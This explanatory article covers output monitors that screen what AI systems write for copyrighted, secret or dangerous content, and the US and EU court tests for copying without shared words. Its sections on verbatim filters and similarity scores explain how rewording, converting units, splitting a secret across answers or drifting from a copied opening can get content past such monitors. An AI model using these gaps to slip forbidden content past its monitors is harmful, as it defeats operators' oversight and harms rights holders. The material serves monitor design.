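# Output monitors that detect forbidden content when it is reworded, summarised or hinted at

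## What the monitor has to recognise, and why matching words is not enough

An output monitor is a program that checks what an AI system has written and then passes it to the user, blocks it, or escalates it to a person or a slower check. Companies run monitors to stop chatbots and coding assistants from reproducing copyrighted text, leaking confidential information or giving dangerous instructions. Catching an exact copy is easy because a computer can compare strings of characters very fast. But the strings no longer match when the content is paraphrased, summarised or hinted at, or when a plot is moved to another setting.

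The monitor sits between the model and the user. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described such an arrangement in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in which authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Separate software filtered what users sent to the language model and what the model sent back. The authors never alleged that an infringing text had reached a user, and the judge compared the software to Google's limit on how many snippets of a book one person could see through Google Books. The US Copyright Office's summary of the case also records that the software kept infringing material from users.

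OpenAI also has a filter against regurgitating books and news articles. A magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs in that litigation describe "Project Giraffe", an internal OpenAI effort, as an attempt to identify and block infringing outputs (Moreno, *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*, 2026).

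A block by a monitor differs from a refusal, in which the model itself declines to answer. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024), a study of how much text models repeat verbatim, excludes some news articles because a GPT or Claude model refused and others because an output filter stopped the text. A refusal depends on the model's training, but a monitor can act even when the model does not refuse.

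Monitors come in two designs. A reference-based monitor compares each output with a stored collection of forbidden items, such as the full text of certain novels. A policy-based monitor judges each output against a written description of what the operator forbids, such as "no instructions for making nerve agents". A safety classifier, which is a model trained to spot harmful content, is policy-based.

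The reference-based design requires somebody to keep a copy of everything that must not get out. (In *Bartz* the judge remarked that neither side had brought up any copies of books that the filtering software might have used.) For a trade secret, that copy creates one more place it can leak from. A policy-based monitor can avoid this, but it is less precise. If the policy mentions only "the potter's firing schedule" and gives no figures, the monitor cannot distinguish the real schedule from an invented one.

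### A lighthouse story and its retellings

Suppose a magazine owns a short story about a lighthouse keeper who forges a dead colleague's letters to his widow. It opens like this:

> Pascoe trimmed the lamp at midnight, sat down at Dunn's table and wrote to Dunn's wife in Dunn's handwriting. He had buried Dunn in March. By June he could misspell "weather" the way Dunn always had.

The table sets five ways in which an AI system might give this content back beside an unrelated lighthouse story. Its last column gives the token overlap with the original, or Jaccard similarity: the number of distinct words that both texts contain, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. (The count ignores capitals and possessive endings, so "Dunn" and "Dunn's" are one word.)

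| Version | Text | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reproduction | The three sentences above, word for word | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | Around twelve, after seeing to the light, Pascoe took the other keeper's chair and composed a letter to Mrs Dunn, imitating her husband's script. He had dug the grave himself that spring. Three months on, he was making the dead man's spelling mistakes too. | 0.14 |
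| Abstraction: summary | A lighthouse keeper hides his colleague's death by forging letters to the man's widow. | 0.11 |
| Abstraction: transposed plot | On a space station above Saturn, a technician goes on sending messages to a dead crewmate's husband in the crewmate's voice, right down to the cough before goodnight. | 0.09 |
| Evocation | That summer the post from the rock was as regular as ever, considering. | 0.03 |
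| Unrelated story | The weather had buried the lamp by midnight. The man on watch sat down at the table and wrote to his wife, in the careful hand he always used in March, that he could be home by June. | 0.64 |

The first five rows get progressively further from the original. A paraphrase keeps the content at the same level of detail but changes the words. An abstraction keeps the content at a more general level. An evocation brings a specific item to mind without stating or naming it, so it works only on a reader who already knows the story. The last row shows the problem with counting shared words. A man's letter home about his leave shares 23 of 36 distinct words with the original, whereas the paraphrase, which keeps all the content, shares only 8 of 59.

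Not every version in the table is forbidden. Copyright covers the story's wording and its pattern, meaning the sequence of events and how the characters interact. Lawyers call both protected expression. Copyright doesn't cover the bare idea, so anyone may write a new story about a keeper who forges a dead man's letters. The one-sentence summary is little more than that idea. A scene-by-scene summary would be riskier, and so would a version set on a space station that followed the original event by event.

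Courts decide where the line falls using the test of substantial similarity, which asks whether the copier took enough protected expression. Judge Sidney Stein in New York held that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes that ruling against the news publishers suing the company. But he also let novelists' claims go ahead based on two ChatGPT outputs about George R.R. Martin's books, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported.

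### A secret glaze

In the second example, a potter's glaze depends on a one-sentence instruction known only to the workshop: "Hold the kiln at 900 Celsius for forty minutes."

| Version | Text | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Hold the kiln at 900 Celsius for forty minutes. | 1.00 |
| Reworded, units converted | Keep the furnace at 1,652 Fahrenheit for two-thirds of an hour. | 0.18 |
| Split over two answers | One answer: "The kiln should sit at 900 Celsius." A later answer: "Forty minutes is enough." | 0.45 and 0.18 |
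| Reversed | Never hold the kiln at 900 Celsius for forty minutes. | 0.90 |

A rival who reads the Fahrenheit version learns the whole secret. The split version also reveals it, but only when the two answers are read together, so a monitor that checks one answer at a time cannot detect the leak.

The reversed version is harder to classify. It shares nine of its ten words with the secret but contradicts it. It misleads a reader who believes it, but still gives both numbers to one who suspects a trick. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that counts as a leak, because no similarity score can determine this.

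The two examples call for different monitors. One for the story has to judge how much of the author's wording and pattern survives, while one for the glaze has to detect the forbidden information in any wording. Copyright would not protect the glaze instruction as a method, because section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act, which the *Bartz* ruling cites, excludes methods of operation, concepts and principles. A monitor built to enforce copyright should therefore pass the Fahrenheit version, but one built to guard the workshop's secret should not.

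A summary of the story can still copy too much of it if it follows the plot closely enough, whereas a vague summary of the glaze instruction ("he fires it fairly hot, for under an hour") is probably harmless because it leaves out the figures that made the instruction valuable.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Because shared words are such a poor guide, many systems compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so a program can compare two texts by the distance between their embeddings rather than by their spelling. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in a simplified example with only two, one text might be (3, 4) and another (6, 8).

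The usual closeness score is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where the top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. With a good embedding model the paraphrase about Pascoe should land close to the original, although two texts can also score high merely because they share a topic.

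A monitor that scores text needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested how much language models copy from novels. It gave each model the first 200 words of a passage and compared the model's continuation with the next 50 words of the book. It counted a case as literal copying if the ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.8. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, possibly with gaps.

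For plots, Chen and colleagues used an LLM judge, which is a language model that compares or grades texts under written instructions. Their judge, Flan-T5-XL, checked whether each of about twenty key events from a novel occurred in the generated story. They counted more than five matches as copying. In the lighthouse story, such a judge might look for the burial, the first forged letter and the copied misspelling. This is much closer to the question a court would ask than a count of shared words is.

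Four rates describe how well a monitor works. Suppose it checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10 retell the lighthouse story and 990 are harmless. It flags 20 of them, 8 retellings and 12 harmless stories about the sea.

- Recall is the share of forbidden outputs that the monitor catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are forbidden, here 8 of 20, or 40%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted outputs that the monitor flags, here 12 of 990, or about 1.2%.
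- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are forbidden, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%.

A monitor's precision depends heavily on the base rate of forbidden content, which can be tiny in practice. OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, a rate of 0.00012%. On those conversations, a monitor with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch all 24 but also raise about 20,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 830 would be correct.

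The publishers dispute that base rate. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced millions of the logs the publishers had requested (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In July 2026 they asked the court to bar the company from relying on the sample. OpenAI answers that the publishers' own experts found similarly small rates, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%.

Both sides' figures cover only verbatim copies. OpenAI also attributes the low count to its safeguards, so the 24 may be the copies that got past them. The designer of a monitor needs the rate for every forbidden form before any filtering, which could be much higher.

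### How a verbatim filter works

The simplest reference-based monitor looks for exact matches. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, has had one since June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the original option blocked any suggestion of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace.

According to GitHub's documentation, the current version compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on the site. Depending on the settings, Copilot then discards a match or shows it with a link to the source and any licence it found. Showing the match with these details is a useful middle course between passing and blocking, because a programmer who knows the licence can decide whether to keep the code. Typically, fewer than one suggestion in a hundred produces a match.

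The filter can only detect code that is in its index. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so very recent code may be missing, and code in private repositories is never included.

A filter can check the output once it is complete and, if it matches forbidden text, have the model try again. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, call this retroactive censoring and point out two weaknesses. If the model gives a memorised passage very high probability, it may produce the same passage on every retry, and the user gets nothing. And if the output begins as a copy but then departs from the source, the complete text does not match and the filter lets it through, including the copied opening.

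Their alternative, MemFree decoding, works while the model is writing. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one from a list of candidates with assigned probabilities. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. If we treat whole words as tokens and set *n* to 6, the procedure works as follows on the lighthouse story.

1. Before anyone uses the model, the operator stores every six-word run in the protected text. The first is "Pascoe trimmed the lamp at midnight".
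2. When the model proposes its next word, the filter joins it to the five words before it and looks up the result. Earlier runs have already passed, so one lookup per word is enough.
3. If the run is in the store, the filter sets the probability of that word to zero and the model picks from the remaining candidates. After "Pascoe trimmed the lamp at", the word "midnight" is unavailable and the model might write "dusk".
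4. The model moves on to the next word and the filter repeats the check.

The model never has to start again, and no stored run can appear in the output.

The lookup has to be fast, and the protected set may be enormous, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits in which each stored item switches on a few positions. To look up an n-gram, the program checks whether all its positions are on. Other items may have switched them on by chance, so the filter sometimes reports a match for an n-gram that was never stored, but it never misses a stored one. For the Pile, a public training collection of about 800 gigabytes, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes.

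To get it that small, they stored only 10-grams that occur more than once, reasoning that models are most likely to memorise repeated text. Storing every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The shortcut makes sense for a whole training set, but the owner of one short story, which may occur there only once, would do better to store all of it, since a few thousand words take almost no space to index.

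If *n* is too small, the filter blocks common phrases, and if it is too large, the filter misses copied passages. Ippolito and colleagues call their choice of 10 very conservative, since it also blocks some common phrases of ten tokens or more. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) compares *n* values of 6, 12 and 24. At 24, the model was almost as useful as with no filter, but the filter did less to reduce similarity to the protected text.

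No setting of *n* deals with rewording. Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree partly to show that blocking all verbatim matches does not stop a model from producing near-copies that a person would recognise at once, and this still applies to every filter of this kind. The takedown study found the same weakness at all three lengths, and Chen and colleagues found that MemFree reduces literal copying but not the copying of plots and characters. Researchers therefore measure exact matches and near-duplicates separately. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the longest common substring for exact matches and other measures, including ROUGE, for near-duplicates.

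A verbatim filter can miss the glaze instruction even when the model copies it exactly. The instruction is nine words long, so a filter on ten-word runs has nothing to store, and its 46 characters are far below Copilot's original minimum of 150. If the workshop set *n* to 4, the filter would catch the copied sentence, but it would also interfere with any harmless answer containing "hold the kiln at", and it would still let 1,652 Fahrenheit through.

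## How courts decide that a work was copied without its words

Judges have had to recognise copying without shared words for more than a century, and they publish their reasons. The problem was hard to avoid with silent films, which had only a few title cards to compare with a play. A judge who counted shared words would have cleared almost every film-maker. *Silent Similarity* (Litman, 2015) finds that most of the early US cases centred on how a work made only of pictures could infringe one made only of words.

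Each court decision gives a monitor's designer a close case that a person has already judged. A US copyright owner who sues for infringement has to prove that they own the work, that the defendant actually copied it, and that the two works are substantially similar. The Copyright Act does not define how much copying is enough, as Sprigman and Hedrick (2019) point out in *The Filtration Problem in Copyright's 'Substantial Similarity' Infringement Test*. Judges have had to develop their own tests, which do not always give the same result.

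### Two comedies about a mixed marriage

Anne Nichols wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, a very successful play in which a Jewish merchant's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic girl and tells his devout father that she is Jewish. Her father, who is equally devout, arrives with a priest too late to stop the wedding. Both fathers disown the couple. A year later, at Christmas, the fathers meet by chance at the couple's home, each with presents for a grandchild, and make peace over the couple's twins.

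Universal Pictures then released *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a film about neighbouring Jewish and Irish families who hate each other. Their children also marry in secret and have a baby, but religion plays no part in the quarrel. The families reconcile after the Jewish father comes into a fortune, learns that it belongs to the Irish father, and hands it over.

Nichols sued and lost in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation et al*, where Hand (1930) wrote the opinion for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Hand accepted that copyright cannot stop at the literal text, because a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. But leaving out some of a play's incidents produces a more general description that still fits the play. As more incidents are left out, the description becomes more general, until all that remains is a sentence about the subject, or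 perhaps only the title. Somewhere along this series of "patterns of increasing generality" the description becomes an idea that anyone may use. Hand wrote that nobody had ever been able to fix that boundary and that nobody ever could.

Hand's method was to find the most detailed pattern that fits both works and then ask whether it is too general for anyone to own. The play and the film shared only a thin plot in which a Jewish father and an Irish father fall out, their children marry and have babies, and the families make peace. He thought copyright could no more protect this plot than the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*.

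Hand treated characters the same way. If *Twelfth Night* were still in copyright, a close imitation of Sir Toby Belch might infringe, but any playwright could use a riotous knight who upsets the household. A less developed character receives less protection. Hand found that the lovers in the two comedies could be described only as "loving and fertile".

Nichols's side had also prepared a chart of the four characters that both works share, listing each one's emotions. Hand found it useless. The chart listed "love" for both fathers, but the father in the play dotes on his son, while the one in the film is overcome just once, by his daughter's distress. A program could easily repeat this mistake by tagging two stories with words like "anger" and "despondency" and counting the matching tags.

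Six years later, in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (1936), the same court, the Second Circuit, found for the playwrights. In their play, a woman wants to marry someone else, but her lover Moreno refuses to let her go. He threatens to expose their affair, knocks her down and orders her to come to his apartment. After he leaves, she notices a bottle of strychnine that her father uses as a drug, and the audience understands that she will kill Moreno. The judges held that MGM's film had taken too much of the play, and that copying is not excused because much of the new work is original.

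That last point is a problem for most similarity scores. Token overlap, for instance, falls when a copier adds material, so a retelling of the lighthouse story inside a long novel could score close to zero and still infringe.

### A stolen program, rewritten from scratch

The Second Circuit later turned Hand's series into a procedure. Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, had to decide whether a company that had sold copied software could stop infringing by rewriting it.

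Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the scheduler's requests for whichever of three operating systems the mainframe was running. In 1984 a programmer called Claude Arney left for a competitor, Altai, and took copies of ADAPTER's source code. He used them to write a similar component, OSCAR, without telling his new colleagues. About 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER.

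Altai learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Its president locked away Arney's copy, shut him out of the project and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on the original OSCAR to rewrite it. They worked from a description of the operating-system services the program needed, and took about six months. Altai accepted that it owed $364,444 for the old version. The appeal was about the new one, OSCAR 3.5, which shared virtually no lines of code with ADAPTER. Computer Associates argued that OSCAR 3.5 still had the same structure as ADAPTER.

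Walker set out three steps, which lawyers call abstraction-filtration-comparison:

1. Abstraction. The court describes the original program at every level of generality, from individual instructions, through the modules and how they fit together, up to its overall purpose.
2. Filtration. At each level the court strikes out whatever copyright does not cover. That includes ideas, and anything a programmer had to write in order to carry out an idea efficiently. It also includes elements that outside circumstances dictate, such as the hardware, and material already in the public domain.
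3. Comparison. The court asks whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how important the copied part is to the original as a whole.

Filtration relies on two older doctrines, merger and *scènes à faire*. Under merger, copyright does not protect an expression if it is essentially the only way to express an idea. The *scènes à faire* doctrine also excludes stock elements that a subject calls for. Walker's example was an earlier dispute over works about the Hindenburg airship disaster, where the court disregarded German beer halls and songs because nearly any story set in that time and place would have them.

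The trial judge had already compared the two programs in much this way and found that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. No similarity remained in the code. A few of the parameter lists (the information that modules pass to one another) and macros resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but they mattered too little to the whole program. Both programs requested much the same services because the operating system required them to. Their organisation charts were alike, but so simple that anyone who knew what the programs did would have drawn the same ones.

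The trial judge had filtered the suspected copy, but Walker told courts to filter the original instead. A defendant's own additions have no bearing on what it took, so analysing them wastes time. Starting from the copy can also make a small but vital borrowing look trivial. Starting from the original is convenient for a monitor, because an operator can do the first two steps once for each protected work, before the model has written anything.

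### Running the lighthouse story through the test

Walker limited his procedure to software and left ordinary readers to judge literary works. But according to Sprigman and Hedrick, the Tenth Circuit has applied it to every kind of copyright claim since 1996, and the Sixth Circuit uses no other test. So a court in Denver, which is in the Tenth Circuit, might well break the lighthouse story down as follows.

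| Level | The story at this level | What the filter removes | Versions that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The three opening sentences | Phrases any sea story might use, such as "trimmed the lamp" | Verbatim copy |
| Incidents in order | A keeper sees to the light, sits at a dead man's table and writes to the widow in his hand. He buried the man in March, and by June he makes his spelling mistakes | The lamp, the midnight watch, the letter home | Verbatim copy, paraphrase |
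| Pattern | Someone at a remote post impersonates a dead colleague to the spouse, and imitates even his flaws | The remoteness, and possibly everything else | The two above, and the space station |
| Premise | Someone hides a colleague's death by sending messages in his name | All of it, as an idea | The three above, and the one-sentence summary |

The unrelated story about a man writing home had a higher token overlap than any version except the exact copy. It no longer counts as a match here, because filtering removes everything it shares with the original (the lamp, midnight, a man at a table writing to his wife). The paraphrase had a far lower overlap but keeps nearly all the elements that remain after filtering. The evocation about the post from the rock reproduces no elements, even though a reader who knows the story will recognise the allusion.

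The space station version is the hard case. The original's misspelt "weather" probably survives the filter best, because a writer who started from the same premise would not need it. The space station version has no misspelling, but its technician copies the dead crewmate "right down to the cough before goodnight". The cough counts as a copy if the court describes the protected element as an imitation so thorough that it includes the dead person's habits, but not if the court describes it as a mistake in one particular word.

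The procedure does not settle which description is right, and the choice probably matters a lot. Hickey argues in *Reframing Similarity Analysis in Copyright* that how a court frames the comparison is strongly associated with who wins, more so than the legal test it applies. Courts disagree on whether to count material the defendant added. A monitor designer who lists the elements of a protected story makes the same framing decisions, perhaps without noticing.

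### Judging by overall impression

Most US courts rely, at least in part, on a reader's impression of the whole work. The Second Circuit's basic test for a novel is whether an ordinary observer who is not looking for differences would overlook them and find the same aesthetic appeal in both works. Courts there often describe this as comparing the works' "total concept and feel".

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so hears much of Hollywood's litigation, requires the plaintiff to pass two tests. Under the extrinsic test, a judge lists the elements of both works, removes those that copyright does not protect, and checks whether enough similarity remains for a reasonable jury to find copying. Experts may help with this analysis. Under the intrinsic test, the jurors then compare the total concept and feel of the two works without experts.

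The phrase "total concept and feel" comes from a 1970 case about greeting cards. The trial court had found nothing to protect, because the cards used common phrases and other ordinary elements. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the combination of text, lettering, artwork and layout was original and that the rival's cards had copied it. This is a serious argument against filtering, because someone who examines the elements one at a time can discard them all and miss the author's contribution, which was combining them. Second Circuit judges have expressed the same worry, saying that under a strict enough filter no painting could be original, since painters have used every colour before. Sprigman and Hedrick call that a weak argument, because nobody claims copyright in the colours, but they don't dispute that an arrangement can be protectable.

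The Second Circuit has also tried a compromise, the "more discerning observer" test, in which the observer sets aside the borrowed material and judges the look and feel of the rest. The court first used the test for a fabric pattern based partly on a public-domain design, but it has been reluctant to apply it strictly. In a later case about alphabet quilts, the trial judge found that the similarities came mostly from unprotectable elements and ruled for the defendants. The Second Circuit reversed because he had not considered the arrangement as a whole.

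Sprigman and Hedrick complain that juries often don't get the benefit of this filtering. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge filters out unprotected elements to decide whether a case should go to trial, and any claim with a little protected similarity gets through. The jury then compares the complete works, often with no list of what to ignore. The wording of the test makes this worse, because jurors compare the works' "total concept and feel", although copyright does not protect concepts and the feel may come entirely from the genre.

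Their main example is the dispute over "Blurred Lines", the 2013 hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, which a jury found had infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". Before the trial, the judge ruled that several shared elements were unprotectable, including the cowbell, hand percussion and backing vocals, but he did not remove them from the recording the jury heard. His instructions defined extrinsic similarity as covering "ideas and expression", a formula the Ninth Circuit had already abandoned, and left the jurors to repeat the filtering themselves. The songwriters had admitted wanting a similar feel, so an instruction to compare "feel" was particularly dangerous for them.

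Sprigman and Hedrick suggest several fixes. A judge could hold a hearing before the trial to decide which elements are protected, and give the jury the list. Jurors could hear a version of a song without its unprotected parts. A special verdict form could require them to name the similarities that persuaded them, so that the judge can check whether those were protected. Sprigman and Hedrick do not expect these changes to solve the problem. Jurors may be unable to "un-hear" a bass line, and removing the unprotected plot elements from a novel is much harder than deleting a track from a recording.

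Lemley had made a similar case in *Our Bizarre System for Proving Copyright Infringement*. He argues that the majority approach is backwards because it allows dissection on the question that suits a jury and relies on the ordinary observer where dissection is most needed. He too prefers the software cases as a model. Ballou replied that the problem is smaller than it looks because judges make the final decision more often than juries do, and added that judges' decisions are much less technical than their elaborate tests suggest. If Ballou is right, judges partly use the tests to write up conclusions they reached by impression. This would weaken the case for filtration as a description of how people decide, though a monitor could still use it as a method.

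Judging by overall impression can also miss copying. The tattoo artist Kat Von D traced Jeffrey Sedlik's famous photograph of Miles Davis on a light box and tattooed it on a friend's arm. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference", but a jury found the tattoo not substantially similar. In January 2026 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the verdict because it could not replace the jurors' impression with its own (*Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, 2026).

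Two of the three judges also criticised the test they had just applied. Judge Wardlaw wrote that an ordinary observer may overlook similarities that analysis would make obvious, especially when the copy is in another medium. Judge Johnstone noted that the Ninth Circuit had never overturned a jury's finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test. Wardlaw would keep the filtering and drop "total concept and feel". On that basis, both judges would have found that the tattoo infringed.

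Their opinions no longer have legal force, because in June the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and vacated the January decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026). Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer urged the larger panel in September to abolish the intrinsic test. Someone who teaches the tests told Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test* that "it's just all vibes". The larger panel does not appear to have ruled yet.

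Sprigman and Hedrick worry that jurors may find infringement when two works share only a genre, while Wardlaw worries that they may miss real copying. If we think of a jury as a monitor, these are concerns about its precision and its recall, respectively.

### Europe's test of recognisable elements

On 4 December 2025 the EU's highest court, the CJEU, decided two furniture copyright disputes together: *Mio*, about dining tables, and *Konektra*, about a modular system. To find infringement, a court has to determine whether the accused product reproduces creative elements of the protected work "in a recognisable manner". Whether the two objects give the same overall visual impression is irrelevant to copyright infringement. That is a question for the separate law on industrial designs, as Co do zasady's *New rules of the game in copyright protection for designs* explains.

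A court must therefore start by identifying the creative elements. These are free choices that reflect the author's personality, so choices dictated by technical constraints do not count. So far, the method resembles Walker's filtration. But Walker disregarded efficient program structures partly because several programmers might independently write the same one. Under the EU ruling, a court cannot refuse protection because someone else might create something similar. As worded, the EU test also sets no minimum amount of copying, and IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025) adds that the work's degree of originality does not affect infringement.

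The court did not decide whose recognition counts. It could be that of the judge, an ordinary buyer or a furniture designer, and the choice might decide the case for the lighthouse story. A reader who knows the original may recognise the misspelt "weather" in the technician's cough, but a reader who doesn't know it would not. A text that only evokes the story should be safe in either case, since it reproduces none of the story's elements.

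It is also unclear how far a ruling about tables applies to novels. Mishcon de Reya's *Have the copyright tables turned* (2026) describes recognisability as a new and potentially significant part of the EU framework. Rosati's *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment* (2025) notes that the court broadly endorsed its Advocate General's opinion. The first German court to apply the test also considered a functional object, the Fender Stratocaster. According to Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf*, the judges described the guitar's creative elements in detail, which is good practice for a monitor too.

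### Rulings on what AI systems produce

US judges have begun to apply these tests to the output of AI systems, mostly at the earliest stage of a lawsuit, when the defendant asks the judge to dismiss a claim. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could amount to infringement. A claim that survives may still fail later because the evidence does not support it, a jury rejects it, or the defendant wins on fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

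In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, over AI-written abridgments of its articles, because shared facts and ideas are not enough for infringement.

In October 2025 the same judge let novelists go ahead with a claim over a ChatGPT summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. He thought a more discerning observer could find the detailed summary substantially similar to the novel, because it retold the plot and carried over the characters and themes.

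The following month another judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, allowed news publishers to proceed with a claim against the AI company Cohere over what they call "substitutive summaries", which people can read instead of visiting the article. The publishers alleged that these summaries took the articles' expression as well as their facts. In May 2026 Hollywood studios were also allowed to proceed with a claim against MiniMax, a Chinese company with a video generator, over videos that show the studios' characters.

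A freelance artist alleged that the publisher Hachette had used AI to turn his artwork into covers for novels by Sandra Brown. A federal judge in New York dismissed his claims because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The headline suggests he may get another chance.

Hand's series of patterns explains fairly well why Stein dismissed the claim over news summaries but kept the one over a novel. Suppose a chatbot compresses a news report and a novel equally, and keeps none of the wording of either. The summary of the report is a list of real events, which nobody owns, while the summary of the novel is a list of events and characters that Martin invented, which copyright covers if the summary is detailed enough. The boundary between idea and expression therefore comes much earlier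 in the series for a report than for a novel.

The Cohere ruling is consistent with this, although it concerns news. Copyright protects a journalist's phrasing and arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves, so a summary that keeps the phrasing and arrangement can infringe. Infringement depends on how much of the author's own contribution survives, and whether the work is news or fiction is only a rough guide to that.

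The heirs of the journalist Ehud Yonay sued Paramount over *Top Gun: Maverick*, claiming that the film took expression from his 1983 magazine article about the US Navy's fighter school. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in January 2026, on the same day it upheld the tattoo verdict. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) presents the ruling as a strict application of filtration, in contrast to the tattoo case, which depended entirely on the jury's impression.

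The ruling on Martin's book raises some concern because encyclopaedias and study guides also retell plots in detail, and a monitor that blocked every such summary would stop much ordinary discussion of novels. Fair use may protect much of that discussion. Stein had not decided that question when he let the claim proceed. By October 2026 the parties were arguing over summary judgment, in which a judge can decide claims without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, filed a brief on the plaintiffs' side. The brief addresses whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, so it does little to settle when a summary is too close to the original.

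### What a monitor can take from the cases

The courts' most useful contribution is a procedure that operators could adapt. For each protected work, a person or a language model would describe the story at several levels of detail, mark whatever any story of that kind would contain, and store the remaining elements. The monitor would then look for those elements in each output. Sprigman and Hedrick's proposals for juries are easy to apply to an LLM judge. It should get a list of what counts rather than a request to compare the feel of two texts, and it should name the elements it matched so that a person can check them. Researchers have already built AI judges around some of these legal tests.

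The greeting-card case suggests that if a work's value lies in how its author combined ordinary elements, the combination has to be added to the list as a separate item. Otherwise the filter will remove the elements one by one, and the combination will be lost.

The cases also supply labelled examples, though some of the labels are much firmer than others.

| Original and suspected copy | What they share | Outcome | How firm the label is |
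|---|---|---|---|
| *Abie's Irish Rose* and *The Cohens and the Kellys* | Feuding fathers, a marriage, grandchildren, a reconciliation | No infringement | Firm, decided on appeal |
| The strychnine play and MGM's film | Detailed plot and characters | Infringement | Firm, decided on appeal |
| ADAPTER and OSCAR 3.5 | Program structure, almost no code | No infringement | Firm, decided on appeal |
| News articles and AI abridgments (April 2025) | Facts | Claim dismissed | Fairly firm, but on the allegations alone |
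| *A Game of Thrones* and a ChatGPT summary | Plot, characters, themes | Claim continues | Shows only that infringement is possible |
| News articles and Cohere's summaries | Facts and, allegedly, expression | Claim continues | Shows only that infringement is possible |
| Portrait of Miles Davis and a tattoo | Pose, expression, lighting | Jury found no similarity | Weak, under review |

The court has not ruled that the *Game of Thrones* summary infringes, so a test set should not label it "infringing". It would be better to label it as a case for escalation, which the monitor should refer for a second look. Nobody can estimate a base rate from these disputes either, because people seldom go to court over easy cases, and many of the disputed works are therefore close to the line.

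No court in these cases set a numerical threshold. Chen and colleagues counted a plot as copied when more than five events matched, which is reasonable for an experiment but has no basis in these rulings. Walker warned that a small borrowing may be vital to the original, and on that view the misspelt "weather" could outweigh several routine incidents. Some proposals define similarity mathematically, by the length of descriptions, but these judges did not use them.

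The tests can also give different results for the same work. The Miles Davis tattoo passed under the "total concept and feel" test, but would have failed under the filtration test that two of the judges preferred. An operator with users in Denver, Los Angeles and Düsseldorf faces at least three different tests. A cautious operator would run both a filtered comparison and an overall one, and escalate any output on which they disagree.

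Copyright decisions also don't help identify content that is forbidden for other reasons. Walker agreed that OSCAR 3.5 had no protected expression, but he said it might still contain trade secrets Arney had brought with him, and he sent that claim back to the trial court. A monitor built on filtration would have let the program through even if it included those secrets.

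## Secrecy rules that forbid information in any wording

Copyright does not protect facts, ideas or methods, so it could not settle the trade-secret claim in *Altai*. An operator who wants to stop a chatbot from revealing the glaze instruction, or far more dangerous information, needs a rule that covers the information itself. US law has such rules for government secrets and trade secrets.

### Government secrets in new words

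*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out how US officials classify national security information. Agencies apply it through Part 2001 of *Title 32* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which was issued under the order. Both were in force in August 2026. These rules bind officials and government contractors, not AI companies in general, but a monitor's designer can borrow their method of classifying information.

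A small number of officials make original classification decisions, which means they are the first to decide that a piece of information is secret. They must be able to describe the damage a leak would do. If they have significant doubt that the information needs protection, they must leave it unclassified.

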